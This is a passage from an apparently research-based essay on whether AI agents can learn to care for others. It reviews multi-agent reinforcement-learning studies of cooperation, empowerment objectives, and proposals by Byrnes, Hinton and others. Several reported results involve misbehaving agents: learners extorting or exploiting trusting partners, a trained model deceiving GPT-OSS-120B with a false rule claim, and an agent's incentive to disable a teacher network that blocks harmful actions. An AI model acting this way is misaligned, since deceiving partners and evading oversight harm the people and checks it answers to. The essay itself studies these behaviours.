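where the sum is over all the goals on the list. They argue for ζ = 2, which favours reliability. Someone who can attain either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power. Someone with an even chance at any of four has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The calculation uses a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes, so it would give passengers in the rewired lift no credit for floors they could reach only by pressing the wrong button.

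To combine people's power, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum is over people and ξ controls how strongly the measure favours those with little power. Take ξ = 1 and two people with 2 bits each. The total is 1. If one has 6 bits and the other none, the total is about −0.02, although the simple sum has risen from 4 to 6. However powerful the first person becomes, the total stays below 0 while the second has nothing. An assistant with this objective would therefore have a strong reason to leave the bystander a way out, provided the designer had counted the bystander as one of the people.

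The planning horizon matters as much, because an assistant that looks only three steps ahead has no reason to avoid removing an option that a person will need at the tenth. Heitzig and Potham add up human power over all future times with a discount factor, and use two more parameters to set how strongly the AI avoids uneven power over time and risky outcomes. Their AI also chooses "softly", favouring actions that lead to more human power but not always taking the highest-scoring one.

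In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham derived much of their objective from axioms and worked out its likely effects in simple situations, leaving larger tests to later work. They concluded that such an objective might be safer than one based directly on utility. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, wrote a year later and do not claim that any of the measures they compared is a safe objective by itself.

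The designer must also choose which goals to list, and this choice can bring back the problem of counting options that nobody wants. The panel of lamps gives its user no power if the list contains only the four meals, but it gives 10 bits again if the list also includes every pattern of lamps. Heitzig and Potham require every state of the world to satisfy at least one possible goal, which makes it hard to leave out things that nobody wants. They suggest drawing the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, so that the AI needs no information about any individual.

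Their measure also does little for a person who wants to give up options, because the AI doesn't infer which goals a person has. When people want a child, for example, the AI takes into account only that one goal is within reach and many others are about to become harder.

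## Cooperation without any term for others' welfare

A designer who rewards an assistant for widening someone's options has already decided that this person matters. To find out whether training alone can make agents helpful, researchers must leave that decision out of the reward. They train several agents together, give each a reward that depends only on what happens to that agent, and observe how they treat one another. In social dilemmas, most such agents end up exploiting each other. But since 2017 researchers have found several training methods that produce cooperation instead, and these results are the best evidence that prosocial behaviour can come from training itself.

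### Why selfish learners defect

Selfish learners can coexist peacefully and even cooperate. In Leibo and colleagues' game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and an agent hit twice by the other's beam is removed from the game for a while. A hit earns no reward, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of training, the agents shot often where apples grew back slowly or where a hit removed the victim for a long time, and much less where apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and both earn a reward if they are both nearby when one catches it. The wolves hunted together more often as the reward for a joint capture rose.

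More capable or more patient agents did not reliably cooperate more. Agents with larger networks shot rivals more often in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, but hunted together more often in Wolfpack, where teamwork is harder than hunting alone. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games.

Results are worse in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used a version in which each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Whatever the partner does, cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2.

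A learner that follows the gradient changes its policy slightly in whichever direction would raise its return if its partner's policy stayed the same. In a single round, that direction is always towards defection. In a repeated game, cooperating can pay if the partner responds to it. Suppose that cooperating now makes the partner more likely to cooperate in the next round, and call the increase in probability *d*. The response is worth 2γ*d* to the player, so cooperating pays only if

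2γd > 1

At the discount factor of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues used, *d* has to exceed 0.52 for cooperation to benefit the learner. A tit-for-tat player has a *d* of 1, so a learner paired with one has good reason to cooperate. If an untrained partner cooperates with one random probability after cooperation and another after defection, the first exceeds the second by more than 0.52 only about 11 per cent of the time. Two untrained learners therefore tend to both learn to defect. Once a partner always defects, *d* is 0 and the player gains nothing by cooperating. Pairs of such learners averaged −1.98 per round, barely above the −2 of constant defection.

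To cooperate, then, selfish learners have to become responsive to each other before both have settled on defecting.

### Anticipating how a partner will learn

Foerster and colleagues made them responsive by changing the learning rule. Their method, LOLA, was an early form of opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how its own behaviour will affect what its partner learns. An ordinary learner improves its return against the partner's current policy. A LOLA agent improves its return against the policy the partner will have after one more step of learning:

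V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Here V₁ and V₂ are the two players' returns, θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of their policies, and η is the size of the partner's learning step. The agent's update gains an extra term proportional to

(∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The left-hand factor is how much the agent would gain if the partner's policy changed, and the right-hand factor is how much the agent can influence that change by altering its own policy. If the agent repays cooperation and punishes defection, the partner's next learning step will move it towards cooperation, which benefits the agent. The extra term therefore pushes *d* up.

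Pairs of LOLA agents averaged a reward of −1.06 per round over 50 training runs, close to the −1 of constant cooperation, and 81 per cent of their play was consistent with tit-for-tat. When they had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, these figures fell to −1.17 and 66 per cent. Foerster and colleagues also tried a grid game in which a red and a blue player collect coins. Any coin is worth 1 point to whoever takes it, but the other player loses 2 if the coin was its colour. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour, falling to about 60 per cent when they had to infer their partner's policy from its behaviour.

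The formula includes the partner's return, V₂, but the agent uses it only to predict what its partner will learn, and gains nothing when V₂ rises. Against an ordinary learner, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners would have, so the steering helped the partner too, though less than it helped the LOLA agent.

The designers gave the LOLA agent a model of its partner. The agent assumes that its partner takes a simple gradient step of known size, and in the basic version it can read the partner's parameters. *COLA* (2022) points out that the gradient-step assumption makes LOLA inconsistent whenever the partner is any other kind of learner, including another LOLA agent. When two LOLA agents interact, each assumes that it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. Foerster and colleagues had tried an agent that expected its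 partner to use LOLA, but it did slightly worse against a LOLA agent than an ordinary LOLA agent did.

### Rewarding influence over others

An agent can also become attentive to others if it earns a bonus for affecting them. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added such a bonus to the ordinary reward for apples. To calculate it, the program compares what another agent is likely to do, given the action that agent *k* has just taken, with what it would be likely to do on average over all the actions *k* might have taken:

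c = Σ KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s) ‖ p(a_j | s) ]

The sum is over the other agents *j*, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose another agent cleans the river half the time on average, but 90 per cent of the time after *k* makes a certain move. *k* receives a bonus of about 0.53 bits for that move, and would receive the same bonus if the move cut the other agent's cleaning to 10 per cent.

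This formula contains no reward for helping, yet groups of five agents with the bonus gathered more apples in both Clean Up and the harvesting game than groups without it. One run in Clean Up suggests how this happened. The influencer moved only when it was chasing an apple and otherwise stood still. The others could not see the whole orchard, but they could tell from its movements whether apples had grown, and this gave it influence over them.

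In another version, agents could send each other symbols, and only the choice of symbols earned the bonus. A listener's actions were still trained on apples alone, so it had no reason to change its plans unless a message helped it find more. Agents that were more easily influenced earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in the harvesting game across 100 training conditions. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that the messages were useful, although settings that produced more competent agents could have raised both influence and earnings. They add that an agent gains nothing by lying to partners it will meet repeatedly, because those partners would stop listening, but this may not hold for a single meeting.

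In one test with two agents, one was trapped in a box and the other could either open it or keep eating apples, which never ran out. Ordinary learners opened the box in 0 per cent of episodes and agents with the influence bonus in 88 per cent, usually within the first few steps. The bonus jumped when the box opened because the trapped agent's behaviour suddenly changed. This could explain the rescue, which looks like kindness because the trapped agent could do nothing for its rescuer. The same bonus could also have rewarded locking a free agent in, if the game had allowed it. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others without cooperating.

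They describe their influence bonus as a social form of empowerment. It rewards an agent for its control over other agents, whereas Assistance via Empowerment rewarded a helper for a person's control over the future. In these games, influencing other agents often meant helping them, because they could ignore an influencer that was no use to them.

### Training with uncertain loyalties

The agents in Baker (2020), *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, shared rewards during training and were then tested without sharing. At the start of each training episode, a program divided the agents into random groups. Each agent's reward became a randomly weighted average of the rewards in its group. Each agent saw only a noisy version of these weights and how noisy it was, and one agent could know much more about the weights than another.

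Baker reasoned that agents who don't know whether a partner is a friend would become responsive, because they have to judge by what the partner does. This uncertainty also ensures that they meet partners worth responding to. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 4, so a player that puts more than a third of its weight on its partner's payoff prefers to cooperate even in a single round. I calculate from the sampling rule that a given player would have such a preference in about three episodes out of eight.

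At test time Baker told the agents, correctly, that they shared nothing. Ordinary selfish learners defected against each other throughout. The agents trained under uncertainty cooperated with each other, and they defected more against a player that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Baker then removed parts of the training to see which mattered:

- When both agents received the same noisy information, they learned to defect. A partner that knows no more than the agent does can reveal nothing through its moves.
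- When agents saw different noisy values but had equal levels of uncertainty, they cooperated but often kept cooperating with a constant defector.
- When partners shared rewards equally and knew it, they never learned to reciprocate.

Some agents also learned to judge strangers by how they treated others. In groups of three, two agents at a time played while the third watched. Baker kept one agent out until the last round and then paired it with a player it had only observed. The agent defected much more often if that player had defected against others than if the player had cooperated. Agents trained without uncertainty never learned this. The effect of reputation was less consistent over longer stretches. After playing with a cooperative partner, agents in some runs favoured that partner over a constant defector by up to 60 per cent, but only when training had included many games against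 earlier versions of the agents.

Cooperation within a group could harm agents outside it. In Oasis, a simulated physical world, three agents need food to survive, but there is only enough for two, and they can attack each other. Among selfish agents, deaths were spread about equally. Agents given Baker's training died less often overall, but in some conditions one agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths because the other two had formed an alliance and kept it away from the food.

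During training, Baker repeatedly rewarded the agents for a partner's success, and they still reciprocated when tested with purely selfish rewards. He did not continue training with selfish rewards alone to see how long this would last. A later observation suggests that the reciprocity depends on the information agents receive about their rewards. In most environments, they did better when that information left their relationships uncertain than when it established that they shared no rewards.

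Concern for others can evolve instead. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2019), Jane Wang and colleagues gave each agent an extra reward computed by a small neural network, which took all the agents' rewards as inputs. The agents learned by reinforcement during their lifetimes, and between lifetimes a program copied and mutated the networks. When the program selected networks by how well the whole group did, the agents learned to cooperate in Clean Up and the harvesting game. The designers didn't specify how the networks should weigh other agents' rewards, but they provided those rewards as inputs and built a preference for the group into the selection rule.

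### Training against varied partners

The more recent *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to leaving out concern for others altogether. Its agents had no shared rewards, no influence bonus and no built-in model of how a partner learns. They played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner gets −1. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against fixed players, without being told which kind of partner it had. Each fixed player had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

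The learners came to cooperate with one another under two learning algorithms, each run ten times. They went back to mutual defection if the researchers removed the fixed players or told each learner at the start whom it was facing.

Weis and colleagues traced the cause by training agents in stages. An agent trained only against the fixed players learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it, using its memory of earlier rounds while its network's weights stayed the same. The researchers then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means cooperating just often enough that its partner still gains by cooperating, while keeping the larger share for itself.

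Suppose an extorter cooperates two times in three after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates averages about 0.33 per round and the extorter about 1.33. The partner gets much less than it would from fair play, but more than the 0 it would get by defecting, so a partner that adapts will end up cooperating.

When two extorters meet, each faces a partner that rewards cooperation. In this example *d* is about 0.67, above the threshold of roughly 0.5, so each does better by cooperating more. Weis and colleagues paired two trained extorters and found that they moved towards cooperation both within games and over training. But with one of the two algorithms, some pairs later went back to defecting.

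This also explains why telling the learners whom they faced undermined cooperation. An agent that knows its partner from the start doesn't need to adapt to what the partner does, so the partner gains nothing by rewarding its cooperation.

The designers' contribution is the mix of partners, which includes no term for anyone's welfare but forces agents to become adaptable and therefore open to pressure. The length of the game also matters. Weis and colleagues chose 100 rounds to approximate an endless game and say this is long enough for networks as small as theirs. A larger network that learned to count the rounds might stop cooperating near the end.

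### Language models in repeated dilemmas

Language models already have some tendency to cooperate in these games, because they have learned from human writing and from training to be helpful. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this tendency persists after reinforcement learning for each model's own reward. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three two-player games.

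One game was a Prisoner's Dilemma with the actions renamed A and B so that the models would not recognise it. In another, players repeatedly divided hats, books and balls that were worth different amounts to each of them. The third, Trust-and-Split, added conversation. In each round, both players receive a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. They exchange messages, then each says how many coins it wants. If they ask for more coins than there are, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Over many rounds, both do best by being honest about their hands and letting whoever values the coins more take them all.

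Ordinary reinforcement learning made every model greedy in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models initially earned more than the greedy payoff but lost that advantage during training. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands truthfully but then proposed taking all the coins.

Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping that is cheap enough for large models. It replaces the agent's advantage in the policy update with

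A₁ + βγA₂ × (discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages)

where A₁ and A₂ are the agent's and its partner's advantages at the current step, and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose an action has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1 for its partner, and βγ is 0.5. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the total is 0.5 and training reinforces the generous action. If they add up to −2, the total is −1.5 and training discourages it. The agent learns to be generous when things have gone well for it and to withhold help when they haven't.

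The agent's reward stays selfish while its partner's outcome enters the update, as in one of the methods that Mohamed and colleagues tested. But here the sign of the weight on that outcome depends on how well the agent itself is doing, and the designers derived the weight from the agent's interest in influencing its partner. The table gives average rewards per round. In the item-division game, the greedy players and unconditional cooperators followed fixed rules that the researchers wrote. All the other players were Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, trained in eight separate runs. Where two figures appear, the first is for the player named first.

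| Players | Dividing items | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy players | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment players | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and unconditional cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Unconditional cooperator and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

The trained players did well together and lost little to greedy ones, but they also exploited partners that always cooperated. Some of this exploitation may come from failed training, since two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two runs treated cooperators as the greedy players in the table did, they would account for the whole gap in Trust-and-Split. In the other game, the remaining six runs would still average about 131 against the cooperator's 114.

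In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, Advantage Alignment players kept cooperating with a partner that always cooperated, although defecting would have earned them more. They had trained only against current and earlier versions of themselves, most of which would presumably have retaliated, so they may never have learned that they could exploit a partner safely. Their cooperation therefore need not indicate goodwill.

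### Changing the incentives or the partner

Piche and colleagues' ordinary training, in which the models drifted to greed, is the clearest test of what happens when incentives change. The models' initial cooperativeness came from earlier training, and a new reward was enough to remove it. Cooperation under Advantage Alignment also depended on incentives. With β set to zero and everything else unchanged, every run became greedy, and the average reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 2.96 to 1.

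Piche and colleagues also stopped training some players and trained a new one to earn as much as it could against them. One of the fixed players was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model run with little reasoning. The new player learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and demanding the coins on that basis, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment player, the new player learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it the most. A partner trained only for its own reward can thus learn to reciprocate, provided it has enough time to learn.

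When Piche and colleagues paired two Advantage Alignment players, both came from the same training run and might have shared habits that players from other runs lack. It is therefore less clear how players from separate runs would behave together. The method also failed to transfer to Olmo 3, a model from another family, whose output became garbled in all three runs, although the researchers had not adjusted the settings for it.

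Melting Pot, a set of test environments from Google DeepMind and collaborators, tests how agents behave with strangers. Developers train their agents in one of more than 50 games, and evaluators then place them among unfamiliar agents whose behaviour is fixed. In some of the more than 250 test scenarios, the trained agents are a minority visiting an established population, and in others they are the residents.

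In a contest based on Melting Pot, the organisers tested agents from 23 teams in 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed whether the best entries had won by cooperating well. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social demands it made, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. For each entry and each demand, Tešić and colleagues estimated the probability (θ) that the entry would meet the demand and a base rate of success (ρ) when the demand was absent. To predict an entry's score in a scenario, they multiplied together one value for each of seven demands, using θ if the demand was present and ρ if it was absent.

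High-scoring entries stood out for their base rates, meaning how well they did when a scenario made no social demands. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity and for following conventions. The winning team wrote its policy by hand for the contest's games. A high score was therefore poor evidence that training had produced general social skills.

The ability estimates are also rough. Some demands always appeared together, so an entry's apparent skill at "teaching" could equally be skill at punishing offenders. Tešić and colleagues kept only demands that were associated with lower scores, and the model predicted performance badly for several entries. More importantly, the contest counted only the rewards of the agents a team entered. An agent that exploited a trusting stranger would gain by it, and its score would not reflect the stranger's loss.

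### Reciprocity, norms and care

Most of the cooperation in these experiments is reciprocity. LOLA agents, Weis and colleagues' learners, and models trained with Advantage Alignment all helped partners whose behaviour depended on whether they were helped. Baker's agents extended this to strangers by observing how those strangers had treated others.

Unlike reciprocity, following a norm means doing what a group's rule requires even towards someone who has given the agent nothing. Letting whoever values the coins more take them all could become such a rule, but players in Trust-and-Split kept to it only while their partners did, and answered a greedy offer with another. When Baker's agents defected against a stranger with a bad record, they may have been enforcing a rule against cheating, or they may have expected the stranger to defect against them. An experimenter could distinguish these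 explanations by letting an agent give up some of its own reward to punish a cheat it will never meet again. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't test this, because it raises the agent's own immediate reward.

An agent that cared about its partner would treat it well even if the partner could neither repay it nor retaliate. Jaques and colleagues' trapped agent was in that position, but its rescuer earned a bonus for changing the trapped agent's behaviour. Weis and colleagues' learners played half their games against partners with random fixed strategies, many of which barely responded to how the learners treated them. Once a learner had inferred that its partner would not reciprocate, it mostly defected.

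## The argument that care must be built in

Nothing in their training gave Weis and colleagues' learners a reason to help partners that would not reciprocate. The argument that care must be built in extends this to selfishly trained agents in general:

1. Training strengthens whatever raises the agent's reward.
2. Modelling other agents can raise that reward without making their welfare count.
3. Where helping brings the agent no return, training therefore gives it no reason to help.
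4. So an agent will care about others only if a designer supplies a source of care.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, proved a narrow version of the third premise. In Balogh's simulated world, people become thirsty and ask a learning agent for water, and the agent can either serve them or continue its own task. Balogh proved that if the agent's reward and observations do not depend on what counts as harm to these people, nothing it learns depends on it either. When Balogh inverted every label for harm and relief, the agent's training was identical. The agent could observe who was thirsty, but it let about 0.35 requests lapse per step.

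The proof takes one line, because a label that never enters training can't affect training. Balogh points out that the theorem does not rule out care arising from richer training, or from what a language model has learned about people. So the theorem alone does not show that care must be built in, since training might produce care as a side effect without giving the agent a reason to care.

### Habits that outlast their reward

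In situations that training did not cover, an agent's behaviour depends on how it generalises. A neural network responds similarly to inputs it represents similarly, whether or not the response brings reward.

In the donation game, helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1. Suppose every partner in training is in need and repays help with 3, so helping is worth 2. The agent estimates this value by adding one number if the partner is in need and another if the partner can repay. If both numbers start at 0, training raises each to 1, because need and the ability to repay always occur together. When the agent later meets a needy partner that cannot repay, it values helping at 1 and refusing at 0, so it helps and loses 1.

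Such a habit may explain why Piche and colleagues' Advantage Alignment players kept cooperating with partners they could have safely exploited. Weis and colleagues' learners were trained against many unresponsive partners and did not form one.

A defender of the argument can reply that such habits don't last. In the example, each unrepaid act of help would lower the agent's estimate, and the agent would stop helping once the estimate fell below 0. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher (Asterisk, *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*), takes a similar view of people. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he argues that a desire persists only if it reflects a lasting pattern in the reward, and that the brain otherwise promptly unlearns it. Elsewhere, he notes that driving was illegal, dangerous and taboo for him throughout childhood, yet he took it up without hesitation when he was old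 enough.

Byrnes assumes that learning never stops, which is true of people but not of every machine. A language model whose weights stay fixed while people use it could keep an unrewarded habit of helping indefinitely. If the habit tracked the other's need, it would meet the behavioural definition of care, even though it began as a way of getting something in return. The third premise therefore holds for situations that training covers and for agents that keep learning, but not in every case.

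The defender's better reply is that nobody should count on care generalising by luck. When Balogh's agent had learned to serve two people by name, it failed a newcomer called Cili in a quarter to a third of cases. A version that processed everyone in the same way served newcomers immediately. How far helping spread therefore depended on how the designer had encoded people. Balogh also found that an agent could keep doing harm after the part that judged harm had been corrected, unless something blocked the harmful actions directly.

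### Whether feelings about oneself spill over

Albarracin and colleagues' selfish agents predicted their partners' behaviour and defected anyway, so an agent can model others without caring about them. But this would matter less if the mechanisms for modelling others usually produced some concern for them.

Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises by default, in an essay that Byrnes quotes and disputes in *Against empathy-by-default*. The brain cannot experience every situation, so it has to learn a model that predicts how rewarding unfamiliar ones will be. The brain represents another person being hugged in a similar way to being hugged oneself, so the model may predict reward in both cases. A creature with purely selfish rewards could therefore come to value somebody else's hug. On Millidge's account, evolution often had to restrict this natural empathy, for instance towards rivals,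 rather than create it.

Byrnes replies with an analogy to tofu and feta, which look alike. A child who loves tofu might feel well disposed towards feta until the first bite. Adults have separate opinions of the two because the brain learns to distinguish things that have different consequences, and another person's hug has very different consequences from one's own. Byrnes accepts that a baby might briefly confuse the two hugs, but he doesn't expect the resulting goodwill to last five minutes.

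Accurately modelling another person's feelings can even produce pleasure at their dismay. One reader of Byrnes's essay described coming from behind in a strategy game, imagining how the opponent felt, and smiling.

However, Byrnes describes how a resemblance could have lasting effects. Suppose someone sees a large spider and then closes their eyes. If only the sight of the spider produced a negative reward, they would soon learn that closing their eyes stopped it. If the thought of a nearby spider also produces a real negative reward, there is no error for learning to correct. Byrnes believes that human sympathy works like this, which is why the thought of a distant friend's suffering can hurt. He and Millidge differ on whether the resemblance changes only the brain's prediction of reward or the reward itself. A change in the reward would last, but it requires special machinery.

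Experiments with machines barely test this argument. Yoshida and Man's possessors ignored their partners' hunger when they could only observe it, but the simulator supplied that hunger as an input separate from their own, so the two shared little that could make concern for one extend to the other. Nagai, Kawai and Asada's robot kept its early links between its own movements and other people's after its vision sharpened, but no reward worked against those links, and they concerned movement rather than welfare. Carauleanu and colleagues' overlap training did work against a contrary reward, but nobody knows whether its effect would have lasted after the training stopped.

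### How much a designer has to supply

Selection between groups can favour helping even if no one writes a term for others' welfare into the agents' objectives. In a simple example with two groups of four agents, each helper lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises every other member's by 1. One group has three helpers, who get 1 each, and a fourth member, who gets 3. The other has one helper, who gets −1, and three other members, who get 1 each. Helpers do worse than non-helpers in both groups, so copying the most successful member of each group would eliminate helping. But the group with three helpers earns 6 in total, while the other earns 2. Replacing both groups with copies of the higher-earning one would raise the share of helpers from a half to three quarters.

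A defender of the argument can say that whoever chose group selection, as Wang and colleagues did, supplied the source of care. That is fair for a computer program but less convincing for animals, since mothers care for their infants even though evolution had no designer. If every process that produces care counts as a designed source, the conclusion is also true by definition and is no use to an engineer.

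In Balogh's more useful version of the argument, an agent can learn to treat people well or badly only if it has at least one "witness", a signal that depends on what happens to them. Selection by group total provides one, because the total includes every member's payoff. A partner who says thank you or retaliates also provides one. A witness is necessary under Balogh's assumptions, but it may produce only cooperation for gain.

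The same difficulty applies to the idea that a well-chosen environment could be enough. Another reader suggested to Byrnes that among very social animals, whose young depend on one another, others' well-being would often predict one's own, and being nice could become a habit. Byrnes objected that adolescents are notoriously indifferent to their parents' well-being even while they still benefit from it. The reader replied that being nice continues to bring good results in nearly all environments, and that people who learn antisocial behaviour have often grown up where niceness didn't benefit them. If that is right, the habit lasts because it is still beneficial, which makes it instrumental cooperation. For an environment to be enough, it would have to produce a habit that continued after the benefit ended.

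How much is built in therefore varies between these studies. Yoshida and Man represented the partner's hunger as a number, while Weis and colleagues chose only a mixture of partners. Balogh's agent falls between the two. It has a fixed list of outcomes that count as harm, such as poisoned water or a missed request, and a rule against choosing avoidable harm. When the water was poisoned, it found without being shown that it could replace the water and still serve the request in time. Balogh concludes that an agent can learn on its own how to care, but cannot learn the need to care.

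### What Byrnes, Hinton and Christian want to build

Byrnes thinks that human kindness depends on specific reward machinery in the hypothalamus and brainstem, though the circuit he proposes is still a hypothesis. This circuit would produce four kinds of reward. Sympathy Reward makes a friend's happiness pleasant and their suffering unpleasant. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to be liked and admired by friends. The signs reverse for enemies, so Schadenfreude Reward makes their suffering pleasant and Provocation Reward makes it pleasant to pick fights with them.

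In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers giving a future AI that learns as the brain does the drives for sympathy and approval, but not the two directed at enemies. He regards the choice of reward function as by far the most important place for a designer to intervene. But he doesn't think sympathy alone would be safe, because a powerful AI that wanted only to increase pleasure might strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip. He hopes the approval drive would counter this by making the AI proud of being honest and respecting what people want. He describes the overall problem as unsolved.

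Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, also wants to build in care, but has proposed a goal rather than a mechanism. At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, he called for AI with "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton expects any intelligent agent to seek survival and control. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Entrepreneur reported that he did not know how to give AI such instincts technically. According to Balogh, when Hinton was asked that November whether work on it had begun, he answered "Not really".

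In Hejuan Zhao's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (2025), Hinton said that evolution had strongly shaped maternal instincts, so that mothers can't bear to hear their babies cry and hormones reward them for nurturing. He also argued that a caring AI able to rewrite its own code would keep its care, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts because the child would suffer.

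Whether an AI would remove its own care depends on how it evaluates its future. Suppose a child's crying lowers the AI's reward by 2 and comforting the child lowers it by 1, so the AI comforts the child. If it could stop the crying from affecting its reward, it could leave the child to cry and lose no reward. An AI that maximized its future reward would make this change. One that judged the future by its present values would still count the crying as a loss of 2, so it would keep its care.

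Balogh has no general result on this question but found a related weakness. In the water world, a teacher network interrupts the agent whenever it is about to do harm. When the agent could disable the teacher, it had an incentive to do so if its reward for serving water was below about 0.82 times its reward for its own task.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. LeCun would hardwire AI systems to pursue only the goals people give them, within guardrails that range from empathy to "Don't run people over". He and Hinton agree that designers must build in restraints. The philosopher Paul Thagard doubts that designers can make AI care, arguing that maternal instincts depend on a chemistry and physiology that computers lack (TechCentral.ie,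 2026). The article adds that simulated caring guarantees nothing once incentives change, and that the idea of a maternal instinct is scientifically shaky and culturally loaded. The concern about incentives is more practical because experimenters can test the effect of changing them.

Brian Christian, who writes about the human implications of computing, is more concerned with what care involves than with where it comes from. His *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025) traces a movement in AI towards something like caregiving. Early designers specified rewards for the machine, as a manager sets incentives for a subordinate. Inverse reinforcement learning made the machine more like an apprentice who adopts a person's goals. Chatbot developers later trained their systems on people's judgements of which of two answers was better.

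Christian sees adopting another's goals as part of care, and notes that by 18 months, children will help an adult who is reaching for something. But a system that served a compulsive gambler's apparent goals would enable the gambling. A good carer sometimes refuses to help, and tries to leave the other person better able to manage alone. On this view, building in care would take more than putting a weight on another's current reward, however large the weight.

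In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) builds on Christian's essay and adds that caring is morally neutral in itself, since members of a drug cartel also care about their operation. Building care into a machine therefore doesn't determine what it will care about or who might be harmed as a result.

### Telling care from help that pays

Christian recounts how the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet. She began force-feeding him water to earn more, but anyone who counted only how often she helped would have thought she was devoted to him.

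One test for care is whether an agent still helps when it can't be repaid, as in the last round of a donation game or with a partner that needs help and has nothing to offer. Either version can miss weak care or mistake a habit of helping for care. Further training without repayment would expose a habit by wearing it away, but it could also wear away real care if no reward supported it.

A finer test is to increase the reward an agent gives up by helping. Balogh's agent received thanks worth 3 for serving water. An agent that serves only for thanks stops once its own task is worth more than 3, and a penalty of 10 for harm raises that limit to 13. If the experimenter removes the thanks, the remaining limit roughly measures the weight the agent gives to the other person's welfare. The test cannot show that this weight is unconditional, because a large enough reward outweighs any finite penalty.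 Balogh therefore uses a veto, which excludes avoidable harm before the agent compares rewards.

An agent may help a stranger to improve its own reputation. An experimenter could remove this motive by shuffling the agents' names and colours between rounds so that nobody knows who helped whom. This works only if the agent can tell that it is anonymous and its partners can't recognise it by its habits. Helping can also benefit the helper without affecting its reputation, as when an agent cleans a river unseen and later eats the apples that grow as a result.

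Human motives complicate the test further. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself being caught and feeling ashamed. He worries that an AI much cleverer than people could devise lies so good that it could barely conceive of being caught, and that nothing would then restrain it. But he notes that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Someone with that concern would keep helping others in secret, though perhaps out of pride rather than care for them.

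Batson's test separates concern for a sufferer from the wish to end one's own distress by giving people a way to leave. Byrnes's account of sympathy suggests that people can also avoid sympathy without leaving, by looking away or by coming to regard the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant, as less than a person, or as actually doing fine. An agent that learns its own estimate of a partner's distress might similarly keep its camera on the partner but learn to underestimate the distress, so the experimenter should compare the estimate with the partner's true state. An agent that stays and helps may still be staying for a reason other than concern, such as a reward for approval.

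**Inferring altruism from behaviour.** Instead of changing the situation to remove one motive at a time, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate an agent's concern from what it does in different company. They assume that agent *i*, in a group of *n*, maximises

R_i = r_i + [λ_i/(n − 1)] Σ r_k

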